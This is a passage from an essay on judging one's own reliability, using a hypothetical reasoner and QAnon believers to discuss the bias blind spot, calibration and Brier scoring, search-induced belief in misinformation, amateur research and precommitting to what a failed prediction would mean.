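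*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,057 people on 18 biases and also found a blind spot. It was slightly larger in people who did better on a test of reasoning (a correlation of 0.20). This is better evidence about ability than West and colleagues had, because they relied on self-reported university entrance scores. But the correlation is weak, and another team had failed to find it.

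Mandel and colleagues suspect that the way researchers ask the question produces much of the effect. Participants read that psychologists have found a bias in people generally, and then rate the average person. They may simply repeat what they have just read, but they have read nothing about themselves in particular. In the first of the two experiments, 74 per cent of participants gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, and only 50 per cent gave themselves one. Pronin's first group of students rated a parent, whom they knew well, about as favourably as themselves. This suggests that the blind spot is partly about how people judge strangers.

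Even so, people seem to be poor judges of their own bias. Mandel and colleagues gave 404 of the participants tasks that measured six biases directly. For five of the six, people who thought they were less biased than others were not clearly less biased. Maya should therefore give little weight to her impression that she is more objective than a QAnon believer, even though it may well be correct.

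### Doubting the doubt

The argument for self-doubt is itself reasoning that feels sound, so it may apply to itself. Suppose Maya accepts the principle that reasons to doubt her reasoning should make her less confident in her conclusions. Capable philosophers, including Lasonen-Aarnio, reject this principle, so by its own standard she should become less confident in it. But if she gives it up, she loses her reason for giving it up, so it seems she could accept it again and repeat the cycle.

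Elga escapes the circle by exempting the principle from doubt. He argues that people's most basic ways of forming beliefs have to support their own use. Christensen thinks the principle can apply to people even when they reasonably doubt it, so Maya should keep following it. The disadvantage is that she would then have beliefs she suspects are irrational.

The circle is less of a problem if Maya doubts the principle only partly. Suppose she was originally 0.95 confident about rents, and the argument for self-doubt would lower this to 0.86. If she is only 0.86 confident in that argument, and she averages the two answers accordingly, she gets

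0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.95 = 0.87

Her doubt about the argument slightly weakens its effect but doesn't cancel it.

Another worry is that the argument justifies doubting everything. On almost any subject, people who feel sure are sometimes wrong, so perhaps Maya should be less confident that Paris is in France. Vavova and Christensen reply by distinguishing two demands. If Maya needed an independent reason to trust each of her beliefs, she would soon have nothing left to reason with. If she only has to revise a belief when she has an independent reason to think she is mistaken, she can keep most of her beliefs. Elga similarly argues that someone who set aside all their moral beliefs at once could not judge whether those beliefs were reliable, and so would have no grounds for doubting them.

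The errors of QAnon believers give Maya a reason to doubt beliefs that she formed in a similar way, but no reason to doubt that Paris is in France. If her opinion about rents came mostly from allies who praised one another's insights and never found out whether they were right, she has reason to be less sure of it.

### What a believer cannot notice

Maya can also point to differences between herself and QAnon's followers. They counted the drops that seemed to match the news and excused the ones that failed, and they trusted an anonymous source whose first prediction was false. A follower could confirm most of this and still believe in the cabal, so Maya isn't assuming what she needs to prove. Some philosophers argue that such facts about how a person reasoned are often too important to set aside, even when someone is trying to judge their own reliability independently.

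Followers can point to differences as well. Many have read thousands of drops, and most of their critics have read none. But reading more drops makes a person more accurate only if decoding them works, and the failed predictions suggest that it doesn't. A difference matters only if it is linked to accuracy, not just to effort.

The differences give Maya much more reason to be confident in her rejection of QAnon than in her opinion about rents. She may never have counted her failed predictions about housing, and she may excuse them as easily as followers excused Q's.

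A mistake can take away a person's ability to notice it, but someone who hasn't made the mistake may still have that ability. So even if QAnon believers' reasoning feels as sound to them as a non-believer's does to her, it doesn't follow that she can't tell whether hers is sound. An old reply to scepticism about dreams is similar. A dreamer usually can't tell that she is dreaming, but this doesn't show that someone who is awake can't tell that she is awake. Likewise, hypoxic pilots feel clear-headed, but that is no reason for a pilot on the ground to doubt her arithmetic.

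How well this reply works depends on whether error is merely possible or likely. Vavova imagines a friend who remarks over coffee that they might both be brains in vats, with a machine producing their experiences. That possibility is no reason to stop believing the coffee is real. But if the friend admits to tossing a coin the day before to decide whether to put the other person's brain in a vat, there is an even chance that the coffee isn't real, and replying that people outside vats can tell they are outside them doesn't help.

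On QAnon, Maya is in the first situation, since nothing suggests that she in particular has gone wrong. On rents, she may be closer to the second. A QAnon follower could give the dream reply word for word, believing that she is awake and everyone else is asleep. Followers already talk of a "Great Awakening". The reply therefore can't show that Maya is the one who is awake, but she can point out that the arrests QAnon predicted never came.

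## Ways to test one's own reliability

The arrests never happened, which settles one question for Maya, but she also wants to know how far to trust her reasoning about things like rents. People recommend many ways to find out, but some would have reassured a QAnon follower as much as they reassure her.

A check is useful if people who reason well pass it more often than people who reason badly. "Have I looked at the original sources?" is a poor check, because devoted followers had read thousands of Q's posts. "Am I trying to be objective?" is no better, because Q told followers to be objective.

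### Scoring predictions

Maya could write down predictions, give each a probability, and count how many come true. After 50 predictions, she might have a calibration table like this invented one:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Maya is right about 60 per cent of the time when she says she is 60 per cent sure, and no more often when she says she is 90 per cent sure, so she should put much less weight on feeling nearly certain.

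Ten predictions can reveal only a large calibration error. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten predictions at 90 per cent will get six or fewer right only about once in 80 attempts, but eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), it often takes 100 or more judgements to estimate how badly calibrated one person is.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reduces such a record to one number. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, define it for a single forecast as

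Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Maya's ten predictions at 90 per cent have an average score of

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

If she had said 60 per cent each time, she would have scored

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

Saying 50 per cent every time would have given her 0.25, so her confident predictions did worse than admitting that she had no idea.

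Maya can't expect to improve her score by exaggerating or by hedging. If an event has a probability p and she states q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what she says, and the term before it is smallest when q = p. She could still get a flattering score by predicting only easy things, such as whether the sun will rise. Karvetski and colleagues avoid this by comparing each forecast with the median of the 11 most recent forecasts by other people on the same question.

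Scoring their predictions would quickly have shown some QAnon followers that they were overconfident. Anyone who gave 90 per cent to each of eight failed predictions, from John Podesta's arrest to a Kennedy's appearance in Dallas, would have had a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. But a follower who was 90 per cent sure the plan was real, and thought each date had only a 20 per cent chance of being literal, would have given each prediction 18 per cent and scored about 0.03. She would also have expected all eight to fail about one time in four, so the failures would not have looked alarming. Scoring also tests only the predictions people make, and a follower can believe firmly in a cabal without predicting much.

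### Whether people can learn to be calibrated

Simply telling people the right answers seems to do little for their calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show a cancerous cell. They learned the correct answer after each of the first 100 images. They were right about 69 per cent of the time on those images, yet almost half their estimates were either 10 per cent or lower or 90 per cent or higher.

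The participants then practised with an AI that was right 94 per cent of the time. Some saw its original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. Others saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were more certain, and the rest saw only its verdicts. When they all later judged new images without help, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. Their accuracy improved no more than the other participants', so they had probably learned mainly to give less extreme answers.

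Feedback may work better when it shows people how often they are wrong. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an experiment in which people answered 35 general-knowledge questions. Half of them learned how they had done on the first five, where the average score was no better than guessing. That half was less overconfident than the rest on the remaining 30. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports two experiments on the use of memory reminders, in which people became better calibrated when they predicted their own performance and then received feedback. Predicting without feedback did not clearly help. QAnon's followers mostly predicted without feedback, because nobody scored their predictions.

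The largest body of evidence on forecasting comes from a tournament that an American intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which people gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. Karvetski and colleagues, however, found no reliable benefit from the tournament's probability training, possibly because their sample included only first forecasts that came with a written explanation. Any benefit from a short course is probably modest.

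Karvetski and colleagues also used a language model to search 55,463 of these explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying a complicated situation. A score combining these patterns correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, but at only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous year was a better predictor than the score.

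People who rated the same explanations strongly favoured long ones. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. A follower who compiled a long dossier of Q proofs could therefore have impressed other people, and perhaps herself, without being any more likely to be right.

Calibration is less certain to carry over to subjects where people rarely learn the answer. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the feedback people received while judging either letters or coloured dots. The feedback changed how confident people later felt on the other task, but not how accurate they were. So confidence can carry over between tasks whether or not it is justified. Maya could become well calibrated about elections and still be overconfident about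 rents.

### Searching online to check a story

Instead of waiting for predictions to come true, Maya could look up a suspicious claim. Schools and technology companies often recommend this, but Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that it can backfire. They gave Americans recent popular news articles and encouraged some of them to search online before judging whether the articles were true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. These are the results for the articles that the fact-checkers rated false or misleading:

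| Experiment | Comparison | Increase in people rating a false article true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers, within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Same people before and after, three to six months later | 6.6 points |
| 4 | Same people before and after, Covid-19 articles | 6.7 points |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, with Google results recorded | 10.7 points |

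In the first experiment, the increase was from about 30 to 36 per cent of judgements. In the second, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Some people might have changed their minds without searching, but the first and fifth experiments had separate control groups and found the same effect.

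Searching for an article's unusual wording can return poor sources. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used that phrase, 63 per cent returned at least one unreliable site, while none of those that used "famine" without "engineered" did. People who pasted in a false article's headline or web address got at least one unreliable result 77 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for other searches.

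Aslett and colleagues found that belief in false articles rose among people who got unreliable search results, but not among those who got only very reliable ones. The researchers did not randomly assign the results, so other differences between these people may have contributed.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Because a search tends to make both true and false stories more believable, someone who doesn't know whether a story is true learns little from it.

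Later research supports part of this explanation. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 searches from the fifth experiment and found that people who recognised a false article had made more searches, on average, and borrowed fewer words from the headline. The researchers then gave search tips to some of 200 new participants, but the tips made no reliable difference to the quality of the results people found. Of those advised to read all the search results first, 78 per cent recognised the false article, compared with 60 per cent of those given no tip, but the groups were small and the researchers did not test this difference. Everyone could search, so the study doesn't replicate the finding that searching increases false belief.

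In a smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people instead found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet, and the average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The two findings are compatible if good rebuttals of those videos were easy to find. Anyone who searched for the exact words of a new Q drop in 2018 would probably have found mostly other followers.

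People can also bias a search without meaning to. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, which found that people choose search terms that lean towards what they already believe. When people picked a food whose health effects they were unsure about, the direction of their search terms correlated at 0.34 with their prior opinion, although only 8 per cent said they were trying to confirm it. In other studies, people were randomly assigned to search for phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and their opinions afterwards differed accordingly.

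Urging people to correct for this themselves did little, but showing them broader search results helped. Maya would therefore do better to search for "effects of rent laws" than for "rent laws work". She could also search for the opposite claim.

### Whether amateurs should do their own research

Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, thinks search terms are only part of the problem. He argues that believers in theories like QAnon often do more research than other people. Some online groups that opposed Covid-19 measures taught their members to analyse infection data. In his view, such research misleads people because they can't judge technical evidence, and expertise in a neighbouring field may not help. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, similarly note that academics pronounce on subjects outside their own field.

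Levy recommends "shallow" research, which means reading reliable sources written for non-experts to decide whom to trust. He thinks anyone who digs deeper should do so to understand the subject, not to check whether the experts are right. He compares this to a school experiment on Hooke's law, under which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. A pupil whose results don't fit the law should assume she made a mistake.

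Philosophers who defend amateur research mostly accept that experts are more likely to be right. Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, lists benefits that the philosopher Jonathan Matheson attributes to amateur research. For example, someone who understands why a claim is true can answer new objections to it, and trying to work out the reasons may make them humbler. Winokur adds that an observer can learn to ask better questions by watching a skilled amateur, provided the problem isn't too hard for either of them.

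Someone who rejects QAnon only because experts do has no answer to objections based on striking coincidences. Understanding how many coincidences to expect by chance makes it possible to answer hundreds of them. Levy also admits that amateurs occasionally expose real conspiracies, especially when experts depend on the conspirators for information.

Levy's advice is good for Maya's question about rents, which takes training in economics to answer. It is less useful for telling a believer from a sound reasoner. A follower who treats Q as the expert can also assume that any mismatch between Q's claims and reality is her own mistake, as many did when they decided they had misread the plan. And some of the most important questions about Q require no expertise, such as whether Podesta had been arrested, which anyone could find out.

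### Arguments that nobody in the room can answer

In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recommends sometimes refusing to be persuaded even by an argument that seems sound. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theory that Venus had once been a comet. The book convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He went on to read other eccentric historians, who were equally convincing but whose theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones on the subject, and decided to believe the professors.

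He calls this refusal "epistemic learned helplessness." He applies it mainly to fields that he knows little about and that are full of deceptive arguments. If false arguments in those fields sound as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion.

Reading incompatible theories is a useful check on one's own judgment. If someone finds five of them overwhelmingly convincing and only one can be true, she has been convinced by at least four false theories. A prospective QAnon follower could have tried this with rival accounts of who secretly runs the world. The check might have failed for committed followers, because QAnon absorbs other theories instead of competing with them. Alexander's experience is only an anecdote, and it would take an experiment to show how often the method works.

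Refusing strange arguments would have kept many people out of QAnon, but it can't show whether a person's current beliefs are sound, because it could also stop believers from changing their minds. As Alexander points out, what sounds weird to people depends on who they spend time with. A follower surrounded by other followers could listen to a good rebuttal, admit that she had no answer, and still reject it as strange.

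Its other drawback is that people miss conclusions that are true but unpopular. In the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer women died after childbirth when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution. He blamed particles from corpses the doctors had dissected, but he couldn't show how these caused disease, and many doctors rejected his advice. Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

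Maya can limit the harm from a mistake by deciding what to believe separately from what to do. An argument she can't answer might raise her confidence in its conclusion from 1 to 5 per cent, which could justify an afternoon of reading but not giving up her job. The man who took a rifle to Comet Ping Pong could have first asked someone who worked there whether it had a basement.

Anna Salamon is more optimistic about explicit reasoning, by which she means working out beliefs and plans from stated arguments. In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), she compares it to a friend who is often wrong but whom people can safely listen to if they know the friend's weaknesses. She advises readers to look at how well different ways of reasoning have worked in the past and to approach a question from several directions. She also tells them to look for their own mistakes as hard as they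 would check someone else's theory if their lives depended on it, and to be wary if their opinions change with whatever they read last.

Salamon's advice to look at past results would have helped Q's followers most. The rest of her advice depends on their applying it fairly, and many would have said they already did. She acknowledges in a footnote that, according to some studies, people can't discount an unreliable friend's advice even when they know the friend is unreliable. Her essay offers no test of whether her advice as a whole works.

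### Deciding in advance what would count

A follower who waits until a prediction fails can always find an excuse, so it helps to decide beforehand what a failure would mean. Suppose that in December 2020 she is 90 per cent sure the plan is real and thinks that, if it is, there is an 80 per cent chance of mass arrests by Joe Biden's inauguration. If no arrests happen, her confidence should fall to about 64 per cent (from odds of 9:1 to 1.8:1). She could write that figure on a card beforehand and give it to her sister. In January she could still reinterpret the missing arrests, but she would have to admit that she had changed her mind about what they meant.

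Medical trials provide some evidence that such commitments work. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported on large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 had found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine could explain part of the drop. Evidence about individuals is more indirect. Karvetski and colleagues checked whether forecasters named conditions for changing their forecast, but this was one of 60 patterns they looked for, and most of the published results concern all the patterns together.

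A dated prediction is a good test of one's reliability only if it includes a commitment, made in advance, to how far one's confidence will fall if the prediction fails. QAnon's followers repeatedly named dates and, when those passed, chose new ones. The test works best if someone else keeps the record.

Writing down what each outcome would imply about a belief also reveals when every outcome would confirm it. Before the inauguration, a follower might write that arrests would prove the plan was working, and that a quiet day would prove Trump had lulled the cabal into a false sense of security. Under Bayes' rule, the two outcomes can't both raise her confidence.

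The closest experimental evidence comes from Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, who in 1984 gave students conflicting studies of the death penalty. The researchers told some students to be objective and unbiased, which resembles Q's advice, and those students still became more convinced of their original opinions. Other students had to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and they did not become more extreme.

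Maya could also ask a well-informed opponent of the rent law to find the weakest point in her case. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that about three quarters of small groups solved a logic puzzle that only about one in ten people solved alone. But once somebody explains the answer to such a puzzle, the others can see that it is right, and political questions rarely have answers like that. For discussion to help, the group must also include someone who disagrees, and QAnon's followers mostly discussed the drops with one another.

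An AI can supply counterevidence when such an opponent is unavailable. However, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) suggests that this does not teach people to judge later claims on their own. Someone who relied on this method would have to ask again about each new claim, including the ones she already felt sure of.
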